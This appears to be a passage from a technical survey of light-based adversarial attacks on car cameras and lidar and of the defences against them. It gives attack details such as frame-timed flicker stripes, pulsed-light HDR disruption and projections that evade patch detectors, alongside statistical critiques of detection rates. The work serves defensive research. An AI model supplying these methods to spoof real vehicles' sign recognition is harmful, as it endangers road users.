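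When light alters a real sign, lidar could only confirm that the plate is there and perhaps show that its outline doesn't match the classifier's label. With pulses 0.1 degrees apart, the measured points on a sign 20 m away are 3.5 cm apart. The corners of a 75 cm stop sign extend only 3 cm beyond a circle of the same width, so lidar could not reliably tell it from a round European speed limit sign at that distance. An upright American speed limit sign is about 15 cm narrower than a stop sign, a difference of four points, which should be enough to tell them apart.

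A second sensor is useful only if the software lets it overrule the camera. The Model X that braked for the projected pedestrian also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could not have detected a flat picture on the road. Nassi and colleagues suspect the car braked anyway because of a "better safe than sorry" policy. That policy is sensible for pedestrians but harder to justify for stop signs, because an unnecessary stop can cause a rear-end collision.

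A mirror beside the road can also make lidar register a phantom, an object that isn't there. *MirrorGuard* (2026) detects these phantoms with physical checks much like those for projected signs. One check uses brightness, since the recorded phantoms were only 14 to 17% as bright as the background at the same distance. Even when the researchers brightened the phantoms to defeat that check, the other checks removed 98.63% of the false returns, and the car did not stop for the phantom in any of ten test drives. An attacker can also target both camera and lidar at once, though this takes far more effort than hacking a billboard. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) concerns coordinated spoofing of the two sensors, and Gupta and Passerone describe an earlier attack that defeats their combination by keeping the camera and lidar data consistent.

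Software can also check one camera's images against each other over time. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that picks out distinctive points in successive frames, calculates their positions in space, predicts where they should appear next and measures the error. It needs less than 100 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and Xu and colleagues report that it detected every kind of spoofing they tested, in simulation and on a real vehicle. The system is broader than PhaDe and DeGhost, two phantom detectors from the same year that cite *Phantom of the ADAS*.

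A laser spot should pass the geometric part of this check because it stays in place on the sign. PhyScout's search for objects whose label changes between frames is more promising. The rotating-LED attack could cause such a change, because many models recovered at 5 m, but the alarm might come too late for a comfortable stop.

### Asking a language model

A vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about images in words, could replace the context network. It could use general knowledge of billboards, school buses and roadworks, which GhostBusters lacks, to judge whether a stop sign applies to the driver or belongs to an advertisement. It might also describe a magenta disc on a stop sign as odd without any training on infrared attacks. The main practical obstacles are computing power and response time, so a car could reserve the model for signs that contradict the map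 or appear suddenly.

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a large vision-language model to train small sign classifiers to be more robust. This process, known as distillation, means the large model does not have to run in the car. The training images contained no attacks, but the tests included simulated shadows and patches of light such as reflected sunlight. The method aims to read an altered sign correctly and does not raise an alarm. This suits a real sign with a false light on it, because the car still needs to know what the sign means. A false stop sign on a billboard needs a different method, because a more robust classifier would recognise it with even greater confidence.

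## Light that changes during or between frames

A rolling shutter records an image row by row, so a lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice leaves horizontal stripes in a single frame. If an attack works only some of the time, the software's reading of a sign changes from frame to frame, which can also reveal the attack. Visible and infrared light both leave these traces, so detectors based on them could in principle complement an infrared filter.

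### How flicker becomes stripes

The depth of the stripes depends on the row time $t_r$, the delay between the start of one row and the start of the next. If a lamp flickers $f$ times a second, one cycle of bright and dark covers

$$n = \frac{1}{f\,t_r}$$

rows. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, presented the GhostStripe attack and tested it on a camera with a row time of 30 microseconds. At 500 flickers a second, a cycle lasts 2 milliseconds (ms) and covers 67 rows, so the bright and dark stripes are each about 33 rows deep. The camera has 1,088 rows and a 12 mm lens. A stop sign 75 cm high and 20 m away therefore covers about 150 rows, enough for just over two cycles.

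A long exposure blurs the stripes, because each row adds up the light over the whole exposure and neighbouring rows share most of it. For a light that brightens and dims smoothly, an exposure of length $t_e$ multiplies the contrast of the stripes by

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f t_e)}{\pi f t_e}\right|$$

The table applies both formulas to the sign in the example.

| Flickers per second | Rows per cycle | Cycles on the sign | Contrast left at 1 ms | Contrast left at 4 ms |
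|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 333 | 0.45 | 98% | 76% |
| 300 | 111 | 1.35 | 86% | 16% |
| 500 | 67 | 2.25 | 64% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 33 | 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

With a 1 ms exposure, an attacker can put one or two clear cycles of flicker on the sign. With a 4 ms exposure, any flicker that keeps most of its contrast is too slow to fit a whole cycle on the sign. Street lamps on mains power flicker 100 or 120 times a second, so at this distance they cause gentle shading across a sign, without distinct stripes.

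### Attacks with coloured stripes

*Invisible Perturbations* (Sayles, Hooda and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to use such stripes to fool image recognition. The red, green and blue parts of an LED lamp flickered in separate patterns, which a program had optimised on a simulated camera. People saw an evenly lit coffee mug, but the software classified it as perfume in 84% of photographs from different angles. The team attacked a street sign only in simulation. The physical attack worked best at exposures of 1/750 second or shorter and failed at exposures longer than 1/250 second.

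In *Rolling Colors*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) shone a pulsed laser into a camera's lens to put one coloured stripe across the whole image, covering the traffic light. On a sensor that the team believes Tesla uses, the attack turned green into red in 86.25% of cases and red into green in 30%. In a more realistic test, a person aimed the laser by hand from 40 to 80 m away at a car moving at up to 20 km/h. Green became red in 9 of 50 trials, and red became green in 16 of 38. The attackers could not predict where the stripe would land because they had no signal from the camera marking the start of each frame.

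GhostStripe addresses this timing problem for traffic signs. If the LED pattern repeats slightly faster or slower than the camera takes frames, the stripes roll up or down the sign and the classifier's reading keeps changing. In road tests at about 10 km/h, these untimed stripes made the classifier misread a stop sign in 54.5% of frames on average, but the most common wrong answer accounted for only 22.4%. Guo and colleagues then matched the pattern to the frame rate and used a roadside rangefinder to adjust it as the sign grew in the image. This raised the average share of misread frames to 81.5%, and the classifier gave the same wrong answer in about half of all frames.

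A second version of GhostStripe also lets the attacker choose which wrong sign the software reports. It needs a current sensor clamped to the camera's power wire to detect the start of each frame. This version made the software read the stop sign as the chosen "priority road" sign in about 83% of frames. An attacker would need access to the car to fit the sensor, for example during a repair.

Exposure time had much the same effect as in the table. At an exposure of 1/250 second, the targeted attack failed at every distance, and other misidentifications were common only when the sign was close. A close sign covers more rows of the image, so slower flicker fits on it.

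### Scrambling the rows or looking for the stripes

Yan and colleagues propose that the camera expose its rows in random order. Suppose a light pulse affects 100 rows. With an ordinary rolling shutter, those rows are adjacent and could all fall within the sign's 150 rows. In random order, they would be scattered across all 1,088 rows of the image, and about 14 would fall on the sign. The team simulated this and published images in which the stripe is broken up, but did not measure how much the attack's success rate would fall.

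Random row order would make the sign's upright edges jagged when the car moves, because neighbouring rows would record the sign at quite different moments. A still image does not show this distortion. In the earlier example of a sign that shifts by 4.6 pixels between frames, two neighbouring rows could be misaligned by nearly that much.

Yan and colleagues also propose a smaller change, in which the camera keeps the usual row order but starts each frame from a random row, so a stripe lands in a different place every time. This would not protect a single frame, but it would make it hard for an attacker to sustain the same false reading. Guo and colleagues also mention shuffled rows, as well as global shutters, which expose all rows at once and leave no stripes, but they tested neither. All these measures need a different sensor or control over how the sensor reads its rows, so updating the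 recognition software would not be enough.

Software could look for the stripes in ordinary images instead. None of the three teams built such a detector, but one might compare the left and right sides of a stop sign's white rim. Stripes follow the sensor's rows exactly, so both sides would change colour at the same heights, which seldom happens with shadows or dirt. A second frame with a longer exposure would be a stronger test, because the stripes would fade while the sign's own markings stayed sharp.

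### Pulsed light and cameras that merge exposures

Many cameras take more than one exposure for each image. High dynamic range (HDR) imaging combines a short exposure, which preserves detail in bright areas, with longer ones that show dark areas. Merging them relies on the assumption that the scene's light stayed the same throughout. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker can break this assumption with a flashlight that pulses 120 times a second.

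At that rate, a pulse arrives every 8.3 ms. Domeke and colleagues cite a sensor design with exposures of 0.8, 6.25 and 50 ms. The longest exposure always contains six pulses, the middle one contains a pulse about three times in four, and the shortest usually contains none. The three exposures then record different brightness levels for the same scene, and the merged image can come out too dark or too bright.

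The effect varied widely between cameras. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were at least 80% darker than under a steady light of the same measured brightness, while several other cameras produced brighter images. The pulses also darkened many frames from a camera that was not merging exposures, so merging cannot explain the whole effect. In simulated daylight, the image changed by less than about 8% even at the closest settings.

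The attack seems to obscure traffic signs with glare more than it causes false readings. The team parked a car fitted with a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the open-source software OpenPilot, and placed the flashlight 3 m in front of the device's camera. A traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23% of the frames. A speed limit sign became brighter and partly disappeared in the glare, but the team did not test whether a classifier misread the sign.

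Domeke and colleagues also tested a defence that works before the exposures are merged:

1. Measure the brightness of the short, medium and long exposures.
2. Compare each one with its normal or recent value.
3. If one differs too much, leave it out or give it almost no weight.
4. Build the image from the other two.

In simulated night scenes, this method caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and rejected no clean exposures. The typical error in the image's brightness fell from 60% to 13%. The test was easy, however, because the team always corrupted the long exposure and no other. Sudden harmless changes, such as headlights coming round a bend, could also make the exposures inconsistent. Discarding the long exposure removes detail from the dark parts of the scene. The prototype took 109 ms per image, while a camera running at 30 frames a second delivers one every 33 ms. The team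 also suggests randomizing the capture times, but did not test this.

### The rotating arm needs a long exposure

Short exposures help against the rotating-LED attack, because the camera records the whole pattern only if the exposure lasts at least one full turn of the arm. Suppose the arm turns 50 times a second, so each turn takes 20 ms. In a 5 ms exposure, each lit blade sweeps a quarter of the circle. In a 30 ms exposure, it makes one and a half turns, so half of the disc receives twice as much light as the rest.

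Varying the exposure could therefore reveal the attack. If the camera inserted a 5 ms frame between two 20 ms frames, a steady lamp would get dimmer but keep its shape, while the disc would shrink to a wedge. Kühr and colleagues did not test this defence, which is inferred from the exposure condition. The LEDs should be bright enough to show up in a short exposure at night, but the sign itself might be too dark to read in that frame.

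A camera that merges exposures could make this comparison without losing any frames. With the three exposure times that Domeke and colleagues cite, each lit blade would sweep 14 degrees, then 112 degrees, then two and a half turns. Software would need access to the separate exposures, which commercial cameras rarely provide. It would also have to avoid flagging rotating beacons on emergency vehicles and ordinary LED lamps that happen to be off during the short exposure. The check would miss the laser and film attacks because their light is steady.

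### Consistency checks between frames

Other detectors compare what the software reports over time. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which checks whether an object moves as its label implies. Tracking software draws a box around the object in each frame, and a small neural network classifies the object from the sequence of boxes alone, using their movement and changes in size. If the camera software reports a person but the boxes move like a car, PercepGuard raises an alarm. In real-world tests with adversarial patches shown on screens and by projectors, it detected 96% of the attacks on average.

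PercepGuard performed much worse when other teams tested it against different attacks. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested it on 147 sequences in which software misclassified cars as pedestrians, and measured an F1 score of 0.78. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shifted the boxes only slightly, and PercepGuard detected 4 of 400 attacked scenes. Against *FlyTrap* (2025), an attack on cameras that follow a moving target, its detection rate was 2.8%, lower than the 5% false alarm rate found in an earlier evaluation.

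This method is poorly suited to traffic signs even when it works as intended. A stop sign and a round speed limit sign of the same size on the same post produce nearly identical boxes as the car approaches. The boxes' movement can show that an object is a fixed roadside sign but not which sign it is. The 96% is therefore weak evidence of how well the method detects attacks that turn one sign into another. *VOGUES* checks whether the parts of the object inside the box behave consistently over time. It detected 96.78% of attacks on object detection and tracking, with 3.29% false positives, but it is also poorly suited to signs, because it was designed for objects whose parts move in characteristic ways and a sign is rigid.

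*VisionGuard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) monitors the car's movement rather than images, on the assumption that an unstable false reading will make the car drive erratically.

1. The software combines satellite positioning with motion sensors to estimate the car's position, heading and speed.
2. It uses past values to make a short-term and a long-term forecast of the car's present movement.
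3. If both forecasts are off by more than set limits, it enters a warning state and starts adding up the errors.
4. If the sum exceeds a further limit within a set time, it reports an attack, and the car can respond by braking.

In simulations and real-world tests with nine attacks, VisionGuard had a higher detection rate and a shorter response time than two earlier defences. It needs little computing power and works with any camera. But it can only detect a false reading that disturbs the car's movement. If an attack hides a stop sign, the car may carry on at a constant speed, which matches the forecasts. Han and colleagues also exclude attacks that change over time, such as those from a screen or projector.

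### A false reading that stays the same

VisionGuard relies on the claim that physical attacks cannot stay consistent as a car approaches. Han and colleagues watched the published videos of nine earlier attacks and found interruptions in all of them. They also present a proof that an attack's chance of succeeding in every frame shrinks exponentially as the number of frames grows. For example, an attack with a 98% chance of succeeding in each frame, independently of the others, has less than a 2% chance of succeeding in 200 frames in a row.

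An attacker does not need to fool every frame, however. In the driving tests described earlier, Zimmer and colleagues made the software read a speed limit as a lower one in at least 98% of frames. At that rate, no more than about one frame in fifty breaks the false reading, which leaves a consistency check very few inconsistencies to detect. Software also normally misreads an occasional frame of an unattacked sign. The classifier that Guo and colleagues used misread almost 5% of a standard set of German sign images without any attack. A check strict enough to react to one odd frame in fifty would therefore often raise alarms at ordinary signs, and voting over several frames would confirm the false reading.

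The proof is also weaker on a real road because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that causes a misreading in one frame will probably cause one in the next. Consistency checks should therefore work best against crude attacks, such as the untimed stripes, whose wrong readings keep changing. Guo and colleagues made their stripes steady because an unstable reading could trigger an anomaly detector.

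Comparing cameras could catch some attacks that look steady over time. *AD$^2$* (2026) trains a neural network to find disagreements between images from three cameras with overlapping views, and between images taken at two successive moments. *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2025) also combines different views with frames in sequence, using two fields of view. This approach is promising against GhostStripe because the attacker times the stripes for one camera, and a camera with a different exposure or frame rate would record a different pattern. The views would agree on a laser spot or a projected film pattern, because it stays on the sign where both cameras can see it.

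### Speed limit signs that really flicker

Of the harmless cases, electronic speed limit signs are the hardest for all these checks to handle. Their LEDs often switch on and off to control brightness, too fast for people to notice. For example, a sign might flicker 200 times a second and be lit for a quarter of each 5 ms cycle. The camera that Guo and colleagues used, with an exposure of 1 ms, would then record no light from the LEDs in about 92 of every 167 image rows. If the sign is 150 rows high in the image, a dark band could hide more than half of the number.

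The band also moves between frames, because at 30 frames a second the sign goes through six and two-thirds cycles per frame. The software might read 80 in one frame and nothing in the next. A stripe detector and a check that compares frames could both raise an alarm at a sign that is working properly. If the software then ignored the sign, it would miss a genuine speed limit.

Colour and structure can help distinguish an electronic sign's flicker from an attack. The flicker's dark bands remove light from the digits and leave the black panel unchanged, while an attacker's lamp tints the whole surface of a painted sign. The LEDs in each digit also usually flicker together at one regular rate, whereas an attacker's coloured stripes follow separate patterns in red, green and blue. An attacker who targets an electronic sign could reduce these differences, but none of the stripe papers tested an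 attack on an electronic sign.

A longer exposure would remove the band. An exposure of 5 ms covers one full cycle of the sign in the example, so every row receives the same amount of light. It would also blur most of an attacker's stripes, but it is too short to record the full disc traced by an arm that turns 50 times a second. By day, 5 ms may overexpose the rest of the scene. Sensors with two light-sensitive areas per pixel could avoid this by exposing the less sensitive one for longer. At night, the camera may need 20 ms or more to collect enough light, which would blur the stripes further but record the arm's full disc.

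## Defences built for any kind of patch

The detectors described so far each look for traces specific to attack light. Researchers had earlier built defences against adversarial patches, which are usually printed stickers. These defences assume only that an attacker controls part of the image. Light on a sign also alters part of the image, so a good patch defence might make a dedicated light detector unnecessary. Several of these defences try to recover the correct reading of the sign instead of raising an alarm.

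### Masking the sign twice

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers parts of the image with blank squares and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. The squares, typically 36 in a 6 by 6 grid, overlap so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. The method works with any classifier, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still called it the state of the art among defences with a mathematical guarantee for single-label images.

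1. Classify the image 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the answers agree, report that label.
2. Otherwise, take a mask whose answer differs from the majority. Leave it in place, add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask, and classify the results.
3. If all these answers match the one from the first mask alone, report that label. If not, try the next mask that disagreed with the majority.
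4. If no mask passes, report the majority label.

Suppose the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If the first mask covers the patch, the label is then right wherever the second mask is placed. If the first mask leaves the patch visible, one of the second masks covers it and restores the right label, so the second masks cannot all produce the same wrong label. Xiang and colleagues proved that the final label is therefore correct for any patch up to the assumed size, even if the attacker knows the defence. They call such an image certified. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, they certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels.

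### Why a hidden digit breaks the method

Covering one digit can make a speed limit unreadable, whereas a dog is still recognisable with one ear covered. Suppose one mask hides the 3 on an unattacked 35 mph sign. The remaining 5 fits 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65, and the classifier picks 55. Most other masks leave the 3 visible and give 35, so the software starts the second round. No second mask can reveal the 3, so all 36 answers may be 55. The software treats this agreement as evidence that the first mask removed a patch, so it reports 55.

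The masks can hide a digit because they have to be much larger than the patch. With $k$ masks along each side of an image $n$ pixels wide, and a patch $p$ pixels wide, the step $s$ between masks and the mask width $m$ are

$$s = \left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil, \quad m = p+s-1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a 9-pixel patch on a 60-pixel image, six masks per side must each be 17 pixels wide.

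Sato and colleagues tested the method on simulated laser spots about 10 pixels across, with two settings for the assumed patch size. The table shows averages over four combinations of sign and classifier.

| Share of images | Clean, 9-pixel setting | Attacked, 9-pixel setting | Clean, 12-pixel setting | Attacked, 12-pixel setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without masking | 95% | 29% | 95% | 29% |
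| Correct with masking | 82% | 4% | 66% | 4% |
| Correct label certified | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong label certified | 13% | 54% | 29% | 71% |

Averaged over clean and attacked signs, the method certified a wrong label in 33.5% of cases at the smaller setting and 50% at the larger one. The larger setting did worse even though it covered the laser spot, which the smaller one was slightly too small to do. In one combination, the spot never fooled the stop-sign classifier, but masking cut the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 0%. One speed limit sign was classified as a truck speed limit of 55 under all 36 second masks, and one stop sign was classified as a yield sign.

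These failures do not contradict the proof, which covers only signs that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. Strictly, a wrong label can't be certified, because the check compares the predictions with the true label. Sato and colleagues presumably counted signs on which the masked predictions agreed on a wrong label. A car has no true label, so it could rely only on that agreement.

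### Training a classifier on masked signs

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness on German signs. With a normally trained ResNet-50, the method certified only 4.8% of the test images. With a smaller network, it certified 1.7%, and none of the 651 speed limit images. On the smaller network, a single mask at the border caused an error rate of about 3%, while each of the four central masks caused one of 50 to 59%.

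The team then trained both classifiers on signs with two masks on them, often over the middle. This raised the certified share to 60.0% for the ResNet-50 and 53.5% for the smaller network. The classifiers probably learned to use the parts of a symbol still visible around the masks. The defended ResNet-50 classified 93.7% of clean signs correctly, slightly below the 96.1% it achieved with normal training.

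Attack light is harder to defend against than the squares in this test, which covered 2.4% of the pixels. The laser spot covered 7 to 17% of the sign outdoors. On a sign that fills a 60-pixel image, a disc covering 17% is about 28 pixels wide, and the formula gives masks 33 pixels wide. Two of these masks can hide nearly 60% of the image, and a classifier cannot be trained to read a number that is completely hidden. An attacker can also enlarge the spot beyond the size the defender assumed. The film-projection attack changes the whole sign, so a mask that covered the pattern would leave no sign to read, as Zimmer and colleagues point out.

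Masking also takes at least 36 classifications per sign in every frame, and at most 666, one for each mask and each pair of masks.

### Looking for a region that dominates the answer

A sticker that works on any object has to influence the classifier more than everything else in the picture. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses this to detect stickers. It finds the region that most influenced the classifier's answer, cuts it out and pastes it onto a set of clean images. If many of these images then get the same label as the suspicious image, the region may be an adversarial patch.

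A large harmless object can also change the classifier's answers by covering what was there. The software repeats the test with the region filled with noise. This noise has little effect when it replaces a small sticker, but it still hides the picture underneath when it replaces a large object. The software compares both results with those of ordinary images and flags anything unusual. On stickers, and on trigger patterns that an attacker had built into the classifier, SentiNet flagged 96.22% of the attacked images on average and passed 95.36% of the clean ones.

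Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *SLAP*, tested it against their visible-light projector attack. The attack itself worked well near sunset, with about 120 lux on the sign and the projector 2 m away. As a car approached at 10 to 15 km/h, two classifiers failed to recognise the stop sign in any frame, and two object detectors missed it in more than 77% of frames.

According to the paper's summary, the projections bypassed SentiNet in over 95% of the frames tested. The detailed results range from 93 to 100%, depending on the classifier, the room light and the filling used in place of noise. The projections get through because they cover much of the sign, so SentiNet cuts out a large region. Pasted onto another image, that region hides the object there, but so does a neutral filling of the same size. The projection therefore looks like an ordinary large object. The attacker also computes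 the pattern for one particular sign, so the pattern doesn't need to fool the classifier anywhere else.

The film-projection attack should evade SentiNet for the same reasons. A laser spot or an LED disc is more compact, but its effect depends on its position on a particular sign, so it might have little effect on the other images and pass as harmless. Neither the laser team nor the LED team tested this.

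### Smoothing the image or hardening the classifier

Smoothing is meant to erase the attacker's pattern before the image reaches the classifier. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. In a row with the values 100, 100, 250, 100 and 100, the median of each pixel and its two neighbours is 100, so the bright pixel disappears, but two adjacent bright pixels would survive.

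The film-projection attack's squares, 14 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, are far larger than that. A filter would need a window of about 20 by 20 pixels to remove even an isolated square. A window that size could also close the gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8.

Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of the image. It adds attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training data so that the classifier learns to ignore the disturbance. This takes extra computing time during training but none in the car.

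Zimmer and colleagues tested both defences on a simulation of their attack at 10 lux, where it is strongest. The attack succeeded in 95.16% of cases without a defence, 61.77% with median smoothing over a small neighbourhood, 67.72% with smoothing over a larger region, and 62.89% with adversarial training. Smoothing lowered accuracy on clean signs by 2 to 3 percentage points, while adversarial training lowered it by only 0.09 points.

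Lovisotto and colleagues got much better results from adversarial training against their projector. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Attack and classifier | Light level | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated film projection | 10 lux | 95.2% | 62.9% |
| Projector, German signs | 120 lux | 99.96% | 20.2% |
| Projector, German signs | 300 lux | 56.5% | 48.2% |
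| Projector, American signs | 120 lux | 100% | 0.06% |
| Projector, American signs | 300 lux | 99.8% | 0% |

The projector results are probably too favourable. Lovisotto and colleagues replayed videos of patterns designed for the normally trained classifiers, and they acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who adapts to the new classifiers. The film-projection attack finds its pattern by querying a classifier. If Zimmer and colleagues queried the retrained classifier, their attacker did adapt, which would explain much of the gap.

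Random resizing and padding, a defence meant to disrupt finely tuned patterns, raised the projector attack's success rate against the German-sign classifier at 600 lux from 12.8% to 51.4%. The attack already allowed for changes in position and size, and the classifier performed poorly under such changes.

### Repairing a sign from several views

In *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition*, Cao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) propose SafeSign, a system that combines several pictures of a sign into one repaired picture to remove the light's effect.

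1. Crop the sign from each picture and resize it to 64 by 64 pixels.
2. Use a neural network to extract the features of each view.
3. Give more weight to the colour channels and views that contribute most to the repair.
4. Merge the views into one image and pass it to the existing recognition software.

The team trained the repair network on disturbances that a second network generated to fool a classifier, so the team did not need photographs of real attacks. The disturbances were confined to blocks of the sign, such as one half or one quarter. The training also rewarded variety in the disturbances, so that the repair network would not learn to remove just one pattern.

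Cao and colleagues tested SafeSign on images with infrared spots, laser lines, shadows and projected graffiti, 3,000 of each. Average accuracy across three recognition models was 94.7% after repair, a gain of 54.8%, presumably in percentage points, which would put accuracy without repair at about 40%. The results differed by less than 1.5% between the four kinds of light, and repairing clean signs changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. Using more than six views brought little improvement.

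The choice of views makes these results hard to apply to a car. According to the paper, the network receives pictures drawn at random from all those of the same sign type. To choose such pictures, software in a car would already have to know the sign type it is trying to identify. Random pictures also make repair easier if the disturbance differs between them, because one picture can supply the part of the sign that another lacks. On the road, a laser spot or a film pattern stays in the same place on the sign, so six successive frames would all lack the same part.

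The word "repair" may also be too strong. The training objective rewards an image that the classifier labels correctly, but has no term for resemblance to the original sign. The network could therefore learn to recognise signs on its own and produce any image that gets the right label. It would then be a second classifier, which an attacker could also try to fool.

### Patterns that nobody planned for

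These results don't show that a general defence is a good substitute for an infrared filter, or for a detector that works well against a known infrared attack. The simulated film projection still succeeded more than 60% of the time against smoothing and adversarial training, whereas the shape-count detector missed about a quarter of the attacked images from a moving car. Recent work has added little evidence about attacks that use light. Kühr and colleagues tested only a filter and their own detector against the rotating LEDs, and Saxena and colleagues tested digital squares and left physical stickers for later work.

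General defences can cover patterns their designers did not foresee. A PatchCleanser certificate, where it holds, covers a magenta disc, a cyan one or a sticker, as long as the altered area fits under a mask. The colour-histogram detector would check only for the magenta. Adversarial training can also carry over to new patterns. Lovisotto and colleagues trained classifiers on small computed changes to pixel values, without any projector images, and the classifiers still resisted many of the projections.

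Training a classifier on adversarial light does not guarantee that kind of coverage. When Cao and colleagues trained classifiers on only one of their four kinds of light, average accuracy across all four was clearly lower than with SafeSign. It was still 13.8% lower when they trained on all four together.

General defences are most useful on a camera that already has an infrared filter. The remaining attacks use visible light in colours and shapes the attacker can choose freely, so they can easily evade a rule that looks for one trace. In tests by Lovisotto and colleagues, adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean signs by less than 0.4 percentage points. A manufacturer could add it without guessing which pattern an attacker will project.

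## What the detection rates mean on the road

The published rates are for single images, but a driver cares about encounters, in which one car approaches one sign. Each encounter produces many images, and nearly every sign on the road is free of attack light. The table gives results for the three infrared detectors and GhostBusters, which detects fake signs.

| Detector | Attack tested | Camera | Attacked / benign images | True positive rate | False positive rate | Never tested on |
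|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-histogram | Rotating LEDs | Sony IMX708 | over 150,000 / 27,000 | 55–99% | 0.007% | Laser, film |
| Speckle, day | Laser reflection | OnSemi | 75 / 75 | 96% | 2.7% | LEDs, film |
| Speckle, night | Laser reflection | OnSemi | 75 / 75 | 92% | 6.7% | LEDs, film |
| Shape-count, parked | Film projection | Mostly Sony IMX708 | 400 / 54 | 98% | 0% | Laser, LEDs |
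| Shape-count, moving | Film projection | Mostly Sony IMX708 | 1,158 / 476 | 75% | 3.4% | Laser, LEDs |
| GhostBusters | Projected fake signs | Camera in a moving car | 5,108 in total | 99.4% | 0% | Laser, film, LEDs |

These rates cannot be used to rank the detectors, because each infrared team tested its detector only on its own attack. With three detectors and three attacks, six of the nine possible pairings have no results. A detector can do much worse on attacks its designers did not choose, as PercepGuard did.

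At least one of the missing tests would take little work. Kühr and colleagues used the Sony IMX708 sensor without an infrared filter, as did Zimmer and colleagues, who have published photographs of signs lit by their lamp. Anyone could run the colour-histogram detector on those photographs after choosing values for its unpublished settings.

### How far 75 images can go

If Sato and colleagues tested the speckle detector on another 75 images, they would probably get slightly different rates. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. One standard version, the Wilson interval, is

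$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of images and $z$ is 1.96.

In the daytime test, the true positive rate was 96% (interval about 89 to 99%) and the false positive rate was 2.7% (interval about 0.7 to 9%). The uncertainty in the false positive rate matters more in practice. A car that passes 50 signs a day and checks each one once could have anywhere from one false alarm every three days to four or five a day.

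At night, the intervals are 84 to 96% and 3 to 15%. The detector caught three fewer attacked images at night than by day and raised three more false alarms. Differences that small could easily be chance, so the test does not show that the detector is worse in the dark.

### Why 180,000 frames count for fewer

The formula assumes the images are independent, but neighbouring video frames are not. If the detector misses the attack in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. Kühr and colleagues took their images from 30-second videos. At 30 frames per second, each video would have 900 frames, so their 180,000 images would come from only about 200 videos.

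Statisticians estimate how many independent images such a collection is worth with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of frames per video, and $\rho$ describes how alike the detector's results are within one video, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The 180,000 frames are equivalent to about 2,000 independent images if $\rho$ is 0.1, and to 200 if $\rho$ is 1. Kühr and colleagues do not break their results down by video, so $\rho$ is unknown.

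This affects their false positive rate most. The 27,000 benign frames would make up about 30 videos, each showing one of two signs. The two false alarms may have come from the same video, in which case the result could be described as one false alarm in 13,500 frames or as one video in 30 with a false alarm. The 95% interval for the second figure is 0.6% to 17%.

The same problem affects the other two infrared detectors. Zimmer and colleagues mention a drive that produced 163 frames. If their other drives were similar, the 476 benign images from the moving car could come from as few as three. Several of Sato and colleagues' images probably show the same approach to a sign, so the intervals above are too narrow.

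### Voting over several frames

A car does not have to act on one image. The software can follow a sign from frame to frame and raise an alarm only if the detector flags, for example, at least three frames out of ten. If the frames are independent and the detector flags each with probability $p$, the chance of an alarm is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

If all ten frames succeed or fail together, voting changes nothing, and the chance is still $p$. The table compares the two cases.

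| Detector and images | Flagged per frame | Alarm if frames are independent | Alarm if frames are all alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-histogram, attacked (20 cm disc) | 55.45% | 97% | 55% |
| Shape-count, attacked (moving car) | 74.7% | 99.95% | 75% |
| Shape-count, benign (moving car) | 3.4% | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| Speckle, benign (day) | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Speckle, benign (night) | 6.7% | 2.5% | 6.7% |

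The colour-histogram detector has the lowest detection rate in the comparison, but it could perform either well or poorly over whole encounters. None of the three papers includes the figures needed to tell which, although each team could calculate them from its own videos.

Whether voting across frames helps depends on why the detector fails. Sensor noise differs from frame to frame, so voting removes most of the errors it causes. This would help the colour-histogram detector when the lamp is a nearly neutral white, because a few noisy pixels can then decide the result. But an orange roadworks sign stays orange for the whole approach. If its lettering sets off the speckle detector in one frame, it will probably do so in most of them, and the vote will confirm the false alarm.

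Distance causes a different pattern, in which the detector misses every distant frame and catches every close one. It still detects the attack, but perhaps too late. A car at 50 km/h needs about 32 m to stop when braking at a comfortable 3 m/s², and about 12 m in an emergency stop at 8 m/s². Collecting ten frames at 30 frames per second adds another 4.6 m. An alarm 10 m before a stop sign counts as a successful detection, but comes too late for the car to stop at the line.

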